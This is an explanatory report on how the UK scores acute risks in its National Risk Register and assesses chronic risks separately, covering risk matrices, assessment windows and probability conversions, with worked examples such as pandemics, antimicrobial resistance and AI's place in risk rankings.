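# Acute and chronic risks in national security risk assessment, and the place of AI

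## How a national risk register scores a risk

A national risk register is a government's published list of the emergencies that could seriously harm its country, with a judgement of how likely each one is and how bad it would be. Typical entries include pandemics, floods, power failures, terrorist attacks and cyber attacks. The register helps the government decide how much it wants in the way of stockpiles, backup generators and trained responders. These take years to put in place, so the government has to decide before it knows which emergency is coming. In a July 2026 press release, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the Cabinet Office called the UK's register a planning tool and not a prediction of future events.

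The UK has published its National Risk Register (NRR) since 2008. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July 2026. It is for people who plan for emergencies as part of their work, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations; households get separate advice. The NRR is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document that circulates inside government and among local emergency planners. Both use the same method, but the government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the NRR and merges others into groups. Officials used to redo the whole NSRA every two years. They now reassess individual risks as evidence comes in, and each new edition of the NRR draws on the latest results.

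The 2026 edition contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, 95 in all, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The linked scenarios are probably extra versions of hazards already counted among the 87, rather than chains of events. The guide gives versions of the same hazard one number and different letters (tidal, river and surface water flooding are 53a, 53b and 53c), and there are exactly eight versions beyond the first in each set.

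The register covers only acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response. The UK government now assesses slow, continuing harms separately. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI.

Central government officials use the NSRA to draw up plans for the most severe risks, including flooding, pandemics, terrorist attacks and armed conflict, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Outside central government, the main users in England are 38 local resilience forums, in which an area's emergency services, councils and health bodies prepare together. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires front-line responders to assess the risk of emergencies from time to time, and planners in the London Borough of Hillingdon use the national register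 as background for their own *Multi Agency Community Risk Register*. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) applies the NSRA's method to acute health risks over the next five years.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes the NSRA as a representative range of risks, which planners can use to prepare for consequences whatever the cause. These users should therefore not expect a complete list. Many different disasters have the same consequences, such as mass casualties, contaminated ground or the loss of power and water. A government that can cope with those has some protection against an emergency that nobody thought to list.

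### One risk from start to finish

The pandemic entry, number 56 in the 2026 edition, is a good one to follow because much of the working behind it is public.

Officials identify candidate risks by consulting departments, the devolved governments, government scientists and outside specialists. They keep those that would do substantial damage to safety, security or critical systems at a national level. Each risk then gets an owner, the department that deals with the subject day to day. For pandemics this is the Department of Health and Social Care, whose initials head the pandemic page of an internal assessment that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made public. The owner scores the risk and is also responsible for planning, response and recovery. The scores therefore come from people who know the subject, but a department may later have to account for a risk it scored itself. Outside challenge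 is the main check on this.

The risk's owner, with expert help, writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The later scores apply to this scenario, not to the hazard in general. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* entry described a respiratory disease that makes half the population ill. Of those who fall ill, 4% are hospitalised and 2.5% die. In a population of about 67 million, that means 33.5 million people ill, 1.34 million in hospital and roughly 840,000 dead. A UK government policy paper gives the same totals for the 2025 edition, and the 2026 guide keeps the assumption that up to half the population falls ill.

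These figures describe an "unmitigated" pandemic. The scenario leaves out any change in people's behaviour and any government success in slowing transmission, so the 840,000 figure is not a forecast.

Much depends on which scenario the owner picks. Before 2023 the published pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, on the assumption that a plan for influenza would largely work for other diseases that spread easily through the air. After Covid-19, which was not influenza, the government widened its planning to cover five routes of transmission: respiratory, blood and sexual contact, touch, food and water, and carriers such as mosquitoes.

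Once the scenario is fixed, the owner estimates its likelihood, the percentage chance that it will happen at least once within the assessment window (five years for a pandemic, two for anything malicious). For accidents and natural hazards, owners rely on data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, analysts weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. They also express the result as a percentage, so that attacks can be plotted on the same chart as accidents and natural hazards.

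Impact is harder to reduce to one number, and the method splits it into seven dimensions:

- human welfare, which includes deaths, injuries, illness and evacuation
- behaviour, including public outrage
- essential services such as healthcare, transport, water and energy
- the economy
- the environment
- security, including the police, the armed forces and the border
- international order and the country's standing abroad

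The owner scores each dimension from 0 to 5 for the scope, scale and duration of the harm, looking mainly at effects inside the UK even when the event happens overseas. The seven scores are then turned into a single impact score, though it is not entirely clear how. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) describes them only as "combined", whereas the 2026 guide says the most severe consequences drive the result. Neither text gives a formula, and the difference could matter because six mild scores would dilute one catastrophic score in an average but not in a maximum.

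The table sets the likelihood bands of the 2026 edition beside two of the impact thresholds from the 2025 edition.

| Score | Likelihood (2026) | Deaths (2025) | Economic cost (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

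The pandemic scenario scores 4 for likelihood and 5, "catastrophic", for impact.

Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, review the scores before they are final. Their members come from industry, charities, universities and local bodies as well as government. They add missing evidence, point out weak estimates and try to remove inconsistencies, such as two departments scoring similar harm differently. For the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office had some panels look at a family of risks, such as cyber attacks, and others at one type of impact across many risks. Reviewing one type of impact across many risks seems better suited to catching inconsistencies, since a department that sees only its own risks has little to compare them with.

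The last step is to plot the risk on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood against impact. Risk 56 goes in the square for catastrophic impact and a 5–25% likelihood. The only other risk in that square is risk 38, water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water.

### Reading the matrix

The matrix lets planners compare dangers that have almost nothing in common. Both scales are logarithmic, and a risk that scores 3 for likelihood is about five times as likely as one that scores 2. All the risks on the chart are fairly improbable. The top likelihood band starts at only 25%, so it includes events that intelligence analysts would call "unlikely" as well as those they would call "almost certain".

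The government also does not treat the chart as a simple ranking. It rates a national power outage as low in likelihood but includes it among the most significant risks to the country, because the failure would spread quickly to water, communications and transport.

Sorting probabilities into bands loses information. If deaths alone decide the impact score, a 6% chance of 250 deaths (15 expected deaths) and a 24% chance of 950 deaths (228 expected) get identical scores, because both fall in the square for a 5–25% likelihood and 201–1,000 deaths. Banding can even reverse the order of two risks. A 4.9% chance of 1,000 deaths (49 expected) scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact. A 5.1% chance of 201 deaths (about 10 expected) scores 4 for both, so it looks worse despite having about a fifth of the expected deaths. Expected deaths are a crude measure, but the same thing can happen with money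 or any other quantity divided into bands. A 2008 paper on risk matrices by the risk analyst Tony Cox is the classic statement of the problem.

Scoring impact in bands loses the most detail at the top, where the highest band has no upper limit. A scenario with 1,001 deaths scores 5, as does the pandemic scenario, with 840,000. The upper limit for deaths in each of the other bands is five times that of the band below, and if the scale continued in the same steps, the pandemic scenario would score 9. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from the BCI, a professional body for business continuity, names pandemics and water failure as the most severe risks now facing the UK. That is a fair reading of the matrix, but it is not evidence that the two disasters would be of similar size.

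Water failure also shows how much a score can change in a year. The 2025 matrix put it in the bottom row, with a "minor" impact, and a year later its impact was rated catastrophic. The government attributes this to further analysis, which pointed to much larger effects on essential services than it had expected, so the change was mainly in the estimate, not the risk itself. Someone planning from the 2025 matrix would have had little reason to prepare for a loss of drinking water nearly as urgently as for a pandemic.

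The method makes some allowance for this kind of error. Owners give each score a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside factors that might change the result. In the 2025 edition, a risk's own page shows the uncertainty as lines extending from its dot. The combined matrix shows only numbers in squares, so a planner who looks at nothing else will miss the uncertainty. Sensitive risks lose more detail because the government plots a group of them at the average of their scores. For example, a group of two risks that score 1 and 5 would appear at 3.

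The Cabinet Office commissioned an outside review of the 2019 method, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* sets out the lessons. The Academy advised planners to base their decisions mainly on impact and preparedness, give less attention to likelihood, and consider several scenarios for a risk instead of one. It also warned that a matrix means little unless its makers define the uncertainty on each axis. The advice on likelihood makes sense for rare events. The number of hospital beds needed in a pandemic depends on how many people fall ill, not on whether the chance of the pandemic was 6% or 20%. But no government can prepare fully for 95 scenarios, so it has to consider likelihood, however roughly estimated, when choosing among them. The government adopted many of the Academy's recommendations in the next assessment, and entries in the register now describe variations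 on the main scenario.

Each position on the matrix refers to an event that happens by itself. In *National Security*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2026) said that the government encourages policy makers to look for linked and compound risks at every update. In *Are we ready?* (2026), published that November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called the resulting plans largely out of date because they prepare for one emergency at a time and not for several that arrive together or set each other off.

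## What makes a risk acute or chronic

In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government defines acute risks as discrete, time-bound events that need a sudden emergency response, such as a major fire, a flood or a terrorist attack. It defines chronic risks as problems that persist for years and slowly wear down the country's economy, its security or the way people live. Examples include climate change and antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve to survive the drugs meant to kill them. The Royal Academy of Engineering gives almost the same definitions in the glossary to its review, and adds money laundering as an example of a chronic risk.

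These definitions combine several questions: whether the harm is an event or continuous, how quickly it starts, how far off it is, and whether the government should respond with an emergency operation or a change of policy. Officials stress different ones in different places. The UK government's web page introducing the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA) calls it an assessment of "medium to long term risks", a description based only on how far off the risks are. The Academy says chronic risks need a different approach because of their slow onset and long timescales. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), which dropped the chronic risks included in the 2020 edition, puts most weight on the type of response. It describes acute risks as those that may need an emergency response, while chronic ones tend to call for strategic, operational or policy changes. It also says that chronic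 risks "generally, but not always" take longer to appear, and so acknowledges that time is not a reliable test.

For most risks, how quickly the risk develops and whether an emergency response can deal with it lead to the same classification. A warehouse explosion is sudden and firefighters deal with it the same day, while biodiversity loss is slow and continuous, and no emergency service could stop it. But drought builds up over months, and the 2023 register lists it as acute. The pace at which a risk changes doesn't reliably separate the two categories either. The Academy notes that the risk of flooding changes more slowly than a two-year review cycle, whereas cyber risks change much faster. Yet flooding is classed as acute, and "changes in the nature of cyber security threats" is one of the 26 chronic risks.

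Another reason the type of response is a weak test is that it depends on the government as well as the danger. A country that ignored antimicrobial resistance until its hospitals could no longer cope would need an emergency response, even though the resistance had been building for decades.

### Form and distance in time

The clearest test of whether a risk is acute or chronic is whether its harm comes as an event or continuously, regardless of when the harm is expected. The table shows this distinction alongside the NRR's assessment window, which is two years for malicious risks and five years for all others.

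| | Possible inside the window | Possible only beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | A flood, a terrorist attack or a volcanic eruption: acute, and scored in the NRR | A catastrophe that becomes plausible only in ten years: not chronic, and too late for the NRR |
| **Continuous harm** | Deaths from drug-resistant infections today: chronic, and covered by the CRA | Routine surgery becoming dangerous as resistance spreads: chronic, and covered by the CRA |

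A volcanic eruption is an acute risk however rarely it happens. In the main scenario of the Cabinet Office's *Volcanic eruption*, an entry in the 2023 register, ash drifts into UK airspace and severely disrupts flights for up to 15 days. The 2023 matrix gives this a 5–25% chance over five years. The same entry describes a much less likely eruption, on the scale of Tambora in 1815, that spreads ash and gas across the northern hemisphere and leads to an international humanitarian crisis. Another eruption of that size may not happen for centuries, but nothing new has to develop before one can begin. It could therefore happen within the five-year assessment window, though the likelihood is very small.

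Antimicrobial resistance is a chronic risk even though it is already killing people. The UK Government's 2023 register put the toll at 7,600 deaths a year in the UK and almost 1.3 million worldwide. A single event that killed 7,600 people would easily reach the highest impact score, but these deaths are spread over time. There is no start date whose likelihood a planner could estimate, and the chance that resistant infections will kill people in the next five years is 100%.

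Officials once tried to plot antimicrobial resistance on the same matrix as floods and power cuts. The 2020 matrix, which the Royal Academy of Engineering reproduces, puts it at the third of five impact levels, with an indicative death toll of 41–200. Deaths were only one of several things that officials weighed, and the figures were a rough guide, but the scenario can hardly have captured all of the harm. The Academy found that it was difficult to define a reasonable worst-case scenario, and to measure its impact, for any risk that does not usually take the form of a discrete event.

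An event that becomes possible only after the five-year window closes fits neither list. It does not belong in the NRR, because its likelihood within the window is close to zero. It is not a chronic risk either, because it is not yet eroding anything and may do all its damage in a week.

Dengue, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, shows the limit of a five-year risk assessment such as the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). According to Health Business' *UKHSA publishes Health Security Risk Assessment*, one HSRA scenario begins with a series of unusually warm summers in continental Europe. The mosquito *Aedes albopictus* then becomes established in London and the south coast ports, and the UK has its first locally acquired cases of dengue. Clinical Services Journal's *UKHSA publishes first Health Security Risk Assessment in boost to pandemic preparedness*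 reports that the agency rates diseases spread by insects and other carriers as fairly low risks for now but expects them to become a greater issue in the longer term. A five-year assessment can include the first cluster of cases, but it has no good way to include a large epidemic that could happen only in the late 2030s, after the mosquito had spread across much of the country.

The gap matters because protection takes time to build. If a defence takes eight years to put in place, and officials start work only when the danger comes within a five-year window, the defence will be ready three years after the danger arrives. The Academy warned that short assessment periods can discourage long-term planning and miss new and emerging risks, and recommended that the government set up a way to identify such risks.

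The CRA partly fills the gap. Its entries include long-term uncertainties, and the UK government suggests that organisations using it imagine how a scenario might develop over 20 years and beyond. A future event can appear in the CRA as a possible consequence of one of the 26 chronic risks, but it does not get its own worst-case scenario or likelihood. An event that follows from none of the 26 may not appear at all.

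A risk assessment can consider when a risk might occur separately from whether it is sudden or continuing. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), more than 1,300 experts considered global risks in 2026, to 2028 and to 2036. The Forum defines a global risk as the possibility of "an event or condition" that would do widespread harm, according to The Indian Express' *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), so sudden and continuing dangers can appear in the same list. Economic downturn is in the top ten for 2026 but 11th in the two-year ranking and 19th in the ten-year one. These rankings record opinions, and a planner could not use them to decide how many hospital beds to provide, but they can include a danger that is minor this year and severe in ten years.

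### Hard cases

A heatwave is an acute risk because it begins and ends, whereas climate change is chronic because it continues throughout any planner's career. The minister responsible for resilience said in the Cabinet Office press release on the new register that the UK had broken temperature records in May 2026 and again in June. Each hot spell is an acute event, and climate change has made such events more likely.

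The distinction between acute and chronic risks becomes less clear as acute events become more frequent. If dangerous heat came every summer, hospitals would probably staff and build for it, as they do for winter, rather than treat it as an emergency. Climate change also does some of its damage without a distinct event, through rising seas and lasting changes to water supplies and growing conditions. It increases flood risk gradually, but the floods themselves still happen during particular storms. About 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding now, and the Environment Agency estimates that climate change could raise the number to 8 million by 2050.

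Animal diseases are on both lists because some come in outbreaks and others are always present. The 2023 register has separate acute entries for major outbreaks of foot and mouth disease, avian influenza, African horse sickness and African swine fever. The CRA says that animal disease often appears as acute outbreaks but can also be a chronic burden. It puts the total cost to the UK of the 2001 foot and mouth outbreak at more than £8 billion, and the cost to the government of bovine tuberculosis, which is always present in British cattle, at £70 million a year. At that rate, tuberculosis would take more than a century to cost as much as the 2001 outbreak, although the comparison is rough because the tuberculosis figure leaves out farmers' losses.

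A pandemic is harder to classify because a single outbreak can begin as an emergency and become a long-running problem. The Cabinet Office expected the emergency stage of its 2023 scenario to last at least nine months, possibly in several waves. After that, it wrote, the government would probably still need response arrangements for "the chronic stage of the risk" and for the longer recovery. In the 2026 guide, health and social care services face much higher demand for several years. A pandemic is therefore classed as acute because of how it begins. An official who first looked at it in its third year, with hospitals working through a backlog and the disease still circulating, might reasonably class it as chronic, like antimicrobial resistance.

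The UK Government changed how it classifies serious and organised crime, though the crime itself stayed much the same. The 2020 matrix had three entries for it, all at the second-lowest of the five impact levels, where the indicative economic cost is £10 million to £100 million. By 2023 the government had redefined it as a chronic risk and removed it from the register. That year's edition put its cost at no less than £37 billion a year, and the CRA has since raised the figure to £47 billion. Growth in crime probably explains little of the difference. More likely, the 2020 scenarios described limited episodes, and most of the harm lay outside them.

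Organised crime consists of events, such as robberies and shootings. Police in England and Wales recorded 6,268 firearms offences in the year to March 2024. Local police can usually handle each one, and the harm is a national problem only in aggregate. So whether a harm counts as an event or as continuous depends partly on the scale at which one looks at it.

Nine terrorist attacks in the UK between 2018 and 2023 killed six people, far fewer than resistant infections kill in a typical week. The NRR still includes terrorist attacks because one could be large enough to need a national emergency response. The CRA has a separate entry for "changes in the nature of terrorism", which covers gradual developments such as online radicalisation and the shift towards knives and cars as weapons.

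### Two kinds of risk or one process

Acute and chronic risks each include some harms that cannot be described in terms of the other, which suggests that they differ in kind. Bovine tuberculosis costs £70 million each year, and no outbreak or disaster accounts for that cost. The UK government notes in the CRA that chronic risks "cause their own harms" besides making acute risks worse. An earthquake can happen without any long-term social or environmental decline. Planners also need different information about each kind of risk. For an earthquake, they want to know how likely it is, how bad it would be and who would respond. For bovine tuberculosis, they want to know whether it is spreading and what would slow it down, which a likelihood score does not help them work out.

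The opposite view is that "acute" and "chronic" describe the same danger at different moments in one chain of causes, as it gets closer and the options for dealing with it change. An older national risk assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has made public, supports this view. In it, officials wrote that the government used several products covering different timescales because different actions are needed "at different stages in a risk's development". One product covered only the next six months, for immediate contingency plans.

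The UK government still keeps some of this idea. At every update of the register, it requires risk owners to show how chronic risks "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate" acute events. An acute event can therefore be one of the forms a chronic risk takes. In the dengue scenario, warm summers, a mosquito species becoming established and the first infections are steps in one sequence, and a health official who acts early can interrupt it before there is an emergency. A pandemic goes in the other direction, starting as an emergency and becoming a lasting burden.

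The idea of a single process explains dengue and pandemics better than a strict division does, and it gives a good reason to act early. It works less well for bovine tuberculosis, which causes damage every year without building towards a larger event, or for an earthquake, which has no earlier stage at which planners could intervene. Harm that comes in an event does differ from harm that goes on continuously, but most entries on the two lists are broad subjects rather than particular harms. "Climate change" and "animal diseases" each include both kinds of harm. A government that assigns whole subjects to one list or the other will therefore keep finding cases that seem to belong on both. It would find fewer if it first identified the particular harm it was trying to prevent.

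## How the assessment window changes a risk's score

The length of the assessment window can change a risk's score even if the danger stays the same. The UK now uses a window of two years for malicious risks and five for all others. For the 2019 NSRA, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering, officials estimated the chance that each scenario would happen within the next year.

In the 2019 assessment, officials also applied a second time limit, listing a risk only if it could plausibly happen within two years. An NSRA method document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made public gives the same limit and explains how officials applied it. They generally wanted evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event would happen in the next year. For an attack, they could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability, and that the UK was vulnerable. Officials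 therefore used the two-year limit to decide whether to list a risk, and the one-year window to score its likelihood. The second limit has caused some confusion. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, later described the window for non-malicious risks as having grown "from two to five years". But the likelihood axis of the 2020 matrix refers to a scenario occurring "in the next year", which supports the Academy's account.

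The present windows date from the NSRA that officials completed in 2022, which was the basis for the 2023 register. In its 2026 guide, the UK government says it uses two years for malicious risks because such threats "can change much more quickly". This is a sensible reason to distrust long forecasts of attacks, because analysts can know little about what a hostile group will want in four years, or whether it will still exist. But a threat that changes quickly may also grow quickly, and then most of the danger lies in the years after a short window ends.

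### What the percentage covers

The Cabinet Office's percentages cover the whole assessment window, not a single year, as it repeats beside the matrix on the online register's *Risk assessments* page. The pandemic scenario therefore has a 5–25% likelihood over five years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 1.0–5.6% a year, or one such pandemic every 18 to 98 years on average. A reader who took 5–25% for a yearly figure would expect one every 4 to 20 years.

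The conversion takes one formula. Suppose that an event has the same probability, p, every year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through T years without it is (1 − p)^T. In every other case the event happens at least once, so the probability of at least one event in T years is:

1 − (1 − p)^T

An event with a steady 1% chance of happening each year has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99^5) of happening at least once in five years and a 9.6% chance in ten. Multiplying the annual chance by the number of years gives 5% and 10%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which the event happens more than once. The error is small for rare events but large for common ones. At 25% a year, multiplying gives an impossible 125% over five years, while the correct figure is 76%.

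On the 2026 scale, 4.9% scores 3 and 9.6% would score 4, so doubling the window would be enough to raise this risk by a point. Something similar probably happened when the UK lengthened its windows, because it kept the likelihood bands as they were. The 2020 matrix has its lowest band at under 1 in 500 and its highest at over 125 in 500, which are the same 0.2% and 25% as today. The table shows the steady yearly probability at the top of each band under the three windows. (Score 5 has no upper limit.)

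| Likelihood score | One-year window | Two-year window | Five-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 25% | 13.4% | 5.6% |

Each band's upper limit is five times the one below, and the window for non-malicious risks became five times as long. An accident or natural hazard whose yearly probability hadn't changed would therefore nearly always have gone up one point, unless it already scored 5. Someone who compared the 2020 and 2023 matrices without knowing this could easily conclude that the country had become more dangerous.

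The two windows also complicate comparisons within a single edition. An attack at the boundary between scores 3 and 4 has a yearly probability of about 2.5%, compared with about 1% for a flood at the same boundary, although the Cabinet Office says that a common scale allows "like-for-like comparison" between malicious and non-malicious risks. The difference matters to a local planner deciding which to prepare for first this winter.

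The formula's result is only as accurate as the yearly probability put into it, which for rare events is often a guess. In a House of Lords debate in January 2023, Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired a committee on extreme risks, gave the example of a solar storm as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859. He said the government had treated such a storm as a one-in-100-year event, then changed it to one in 200 because more than a century had passed without one. He thought this an odd approach to probability. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 37% chance of not happening in a given century, so one quiet century is weak evidence for halving the estimate. With a five-year window, the change would not affect the score, because the resulting probabilities of 4.9% and 2.5% are both in band 3.

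### Threats that grow

If the probability changes from year to year, the chance of getting through the whole window is the product of the chances of getting through each year. The probability of at least one event becomes:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

Here p₁ is the probability in the first year, p₂ the probability in the second if nothing has happened by then, and so on. These definitions do not require the years to be independent.

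If a threat's annual likelihood starts at 0.2% and doubles each year, it reaches 3.2% in the fifth year. The likelihood that the threat occurs is 0.6% over two years, which scores 2, and 6.1% over five years, which scores 4. About half of the five-year figure comes from the fifth year. The next table compares this threat with the steady risk of 1% a year, with scores in brackets.

| Window | Steady 1% a year | 0.2% in the first year, then doubling |
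|---|---|---|
| Two years | 2.0% (3) | 0.6% (2) |
| Five years | 4.9% (3) | 6.1% (4) |
| Eight years | 7.7% (4) | 43% (5) |

The steady risk is more than three times as likely as the growing one over two years, but less likely over five. A government that ranked the two by likelihood would therefore rank the growing risk second or first depending on the window it used. The numbers are invented, and no threat could keep doubling like this for long, because its probability would exceed 100% in the tenth year.

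The example also shows why officials might prefer the shorter window. If the threat stops growing after the second year and stays at 0.4% a year, the five-year likelihood is 1.8% instead of 6.1%, and the score is 3 instead of 4. The two-year likelihood is 0.6% either way, so an analyst can give it without knowing which path the threat will take. The two-year figure is therefore more reliable, but it doesn't distinguish a threat that is about to level off from one that will be 16 times as likely in the fifth year as in the first. Giving both figures would be better, with a wide range on the five-year one. This would not need a new method, because the register already shows uncertainty on the pages for individual risks.

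Frequent revision removes some of the problem. If officials reassessed the doubling threat every year and kept the two-year window, its likelihood would rise from 0.6% to 1.2%, 2.4%, 4.7% and then 9.4%, reaching a score of 4 at the start of the fifth year. Annual reassessment is good enough if the response is quick, such as a software update or extra police patrols.

A two-year window is too short if the defence takes years to build. Suppose a score of 4 prompts the government to start work on a defence that takes four years. With the two-year window, work begins at the start of the fifth year and ends at the start of the ninth, when there is a 43% chance that the event has already happened. With the five-year window, the threat scores 4 from the outset and the defence is ready at the start of the fifth year, when that chance is only 3%. Revising the two-year score every month would bring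 the start of work forward by less than a year. Lord Arbuthnot gave the Lords a real example of the same problem. He said that ten years earlier someone had rejected an investment in a power station because it would not produce electricity for ten years, and that the station could now have been helping with the cost of living crisis.

The Academy argued for putting impact and preparedness ahead of likelihood, but thought likelihood would still matter where a country could not expand its response quickly. It also warned that long assessment periods can make it unclear who is responsible for acting. A minister can much more easily leave a danger to a successor if it is expected in 15 years rather than three.

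### How far ahead to plan

In the same Lords debate Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, complained that the published likelihoods covered only the next two years (one year, by the Academy's account). He said this was not enough for threats that might be rising year on year, "as they surely are for engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks", and that the country should plan "maybe 20 years ahead". Another member of the committee, Lord Clement-Jones, quoted evidence from Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser: "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

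In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), Lord Clement-Jones asked the minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, whether the government would look more than five years ahead. She agreed that "the main focus is on the next five years", said she sympathised with his point because extreme risks would not necessarily arrive tomorrow, and offered to discuss it further. Separately, she told peers that the government was working on chronic risks, including climate change and AI.

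The longer windows only partly addressed Lord Rees's complaint, because his argument applies best to malicious threats, which got the smaller extension. Malicious threats such as cyber attacks are assessed over two years, as the deliberate release of an engineered virus would be. Accidents and natural hazards, most of which change more slowly, are assessed over five years.

A 20-year likelihood score would also have a drawback, at least with the present bands. At a steady rate, the pandemic scenario's 5–25% likelihood over five years becomes 19–68% over twenty. Any steady risk with a five-year likelihood above about 7% would fall in the top band, so the government would have to redraw the bands for the matrix to separate the risks that planners most need to compare. But Lord Rees was asking for longer planning, which does not require a 20-year score.

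The World Economic Forum's survey covers a longer period without estimating probabilities. *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th out of 33 risks over two years and 5th over ten. This climb of 25 places is the largest of any risk, just ahead of biodiversity loss, which climbs 24 places from 26th to 2nd. Geoeconomic confrontation (the use of sanctions, tariffs and similar measures against other countries) ranks first over two years but falls outside the top ten over ten years. In its press release, the World Economic Forum said that AI's rise in the ranking reflected anxiety about jobs, societies and security.

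These ranks reflect how severe people expect the harm to be, not how probable it is. The Forum asked respondents to rate the likely impact of each risk from 1 to 7 over each period, and 1,105 of them rated at least one. It then ranked the risks by average rating. The move from 30th to 5th therefore can't be used in the formulas above, and it doesn't show how many times more likely AI disasters will be in the 2030s. Some respondents may still have taken probability into account by giving a low rating to harm they did not expect within two years.

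The Forum offers two explanations for AI's low two-year rank. Respondents may think the harm is still fairly distant, or they may regard it as part of other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If the second explanation is right, 30th place understates how much AI worries them now, because misinformation and disinformation is second on the two-year list. Another result also suggests that 30th place understates their current worry. When the Forum asked for the single risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, AI came 8th, with 4% of the answers. But a small group with strong fears can produce that result even if most people rate the near-term severity as low. The survey is good evidence that the choice of horizon can reorder a list of risks, but weaker evidence that the danger from AI is a decade away.

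How often officials review a risk is a separate choice from how many years its score covers. The Academy recommended replacing the fixed two-year review cycle with reviews of each risk timed to how quickly it changes. A serious event or near miss, in the UK or abroad, would prompt an immediate review of the risk concerned and any related ones. Each assessment would also show what had changed since the last, so that planners could see whether a new score came from new evidence, a better defence or a different method.

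The government now reassesses risks one by one, which is close to what the Academy wanted, but in its 2026 guide it promises to update the public register only "at appropriate intervals", without specifying them. For planners outside government, this matters most for attacks, because the published two-year likelihood of a growing threat can be too low within months.

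## How the UK assesses chronic risks

The government does not give chronic risks a likelihood score, so they have no assessment window. When officials dropped them from the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office said they needed a separate process, which it was setting up. That process led to the CRA, which the Cabinet Office produced with the Government Office for Science, the body that advises ministers on scientific evidence and long-term trends. The government published the CRA on 8 July 2025. The Resilience Action Plan, published alongside it, describes the public text as a version of an "internal, classified document" (UK Government, 2025), so officials may have more information than outside readers do.

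### Building the assessment

Officials consulted departments and outside experts and chose 26 risks in seven themes: security (3 risks), technology and cyber security (5), geopolitics (2), the environment (4), society (3), biosecurity (6) and the economy (3). An acute risk must threaten substantial damage at a national level to be included in the NSRA. The UK government gives no such test for the CRA, so it is hard to tell why the list includes plant pests but not, for example, public debt. The published document assesses only 25 of the 26 risks. It has no entry for the use of end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message, and the government says only that its analysis of the subject is under review.

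For each risk, officials gathered evidence from published research and asked academics and other departments to challenge it. They used this evidence mainly to describe the present. They described the future using existing government scenarios, and ran workshops to generate ideas where there were none.

Officials then mapped how the risks affect one another, looking for the chronic and acute risks most likely to interact. The published map shows the direction of each link but not its strength. It marks a link as "reinforcing" if one risk makes the other worse, or "diminishing" if it makes the other milder. Officials used the results to write harder scenarios that policy makers could test their plans against.

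The government says it did not use the register's method because the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes traditional probabilistic assessments of impact "less effective". Enduring risks have no distinct event whose likelihood can be scored. Systemic risks are hard to assess because the harm passes through many other risks and depends on how governments, companies and other countries respond to all of them. Analysts can perhaps assume those responses will stay the same for five years, but not for twenty.

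A forecaster can still put a probability on a chronic risk by naming a quantity and a date, such as more than 80,000 severe antibiotic-resistant infections a year in England by 2035. The climate entry includes a forecast of roughly this kind, that without rapid cuts in emissions the world is likely to reach 1.5°C of warming in the early 2030s. Climate scientists can make such forecasts because they have long records and physical models.

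Forecasts for antimicrobial resistance are less reliable. Severe resistant infections in England rose by 6.6% between 2020 and 2022, to nearly 58,000. If they kept rising at that rate, there would be about 88,000 a year by 2035. But infections had fallen during the Covid-19 pandemic, so much of the rise was probably a return to normal. For a risk such as "challenges to international institutions", it is not even clear what to count. The government's reasoning is therefore convincing for some of the 26 risks but weaker for others, especially climate change.

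### The entry on antimicrobial resistance

Each entry takes up a few pages and follows much the same plan. The table summarises the one on antimicrobial resistance.

| Part of the entry | Main content |
|---|---|
| Definition | Microbes evolve to resist treatment, which increases the risk of severe illness and death |
| Current evidence | People's use of antibiotics rose 46% worldwide between 2000 and 2018 but has recently fallen in the UK |
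| Example vulnerabilities | Babies, older people and those with weak immune systems; hospitals, where longer stays leave fewer free beds; farms |
| Example mitigations | A five-year national action plan launched in 2024; funding for poorer countries |
| Additional benefits of action | Healthier farm animals and less polluted water |
| Short-term trajectories | Treatments may fail in animals, and UK farms may find it harder to keep cutting their use of antimicrobials |
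| Longer-term uncertainties | Global use may stop rising, or microbes that resist several drugs may come to dominate healthcare |
| Connections | Resistance makes infectious diseases harder to treat and weakens preparations for a pandemic |

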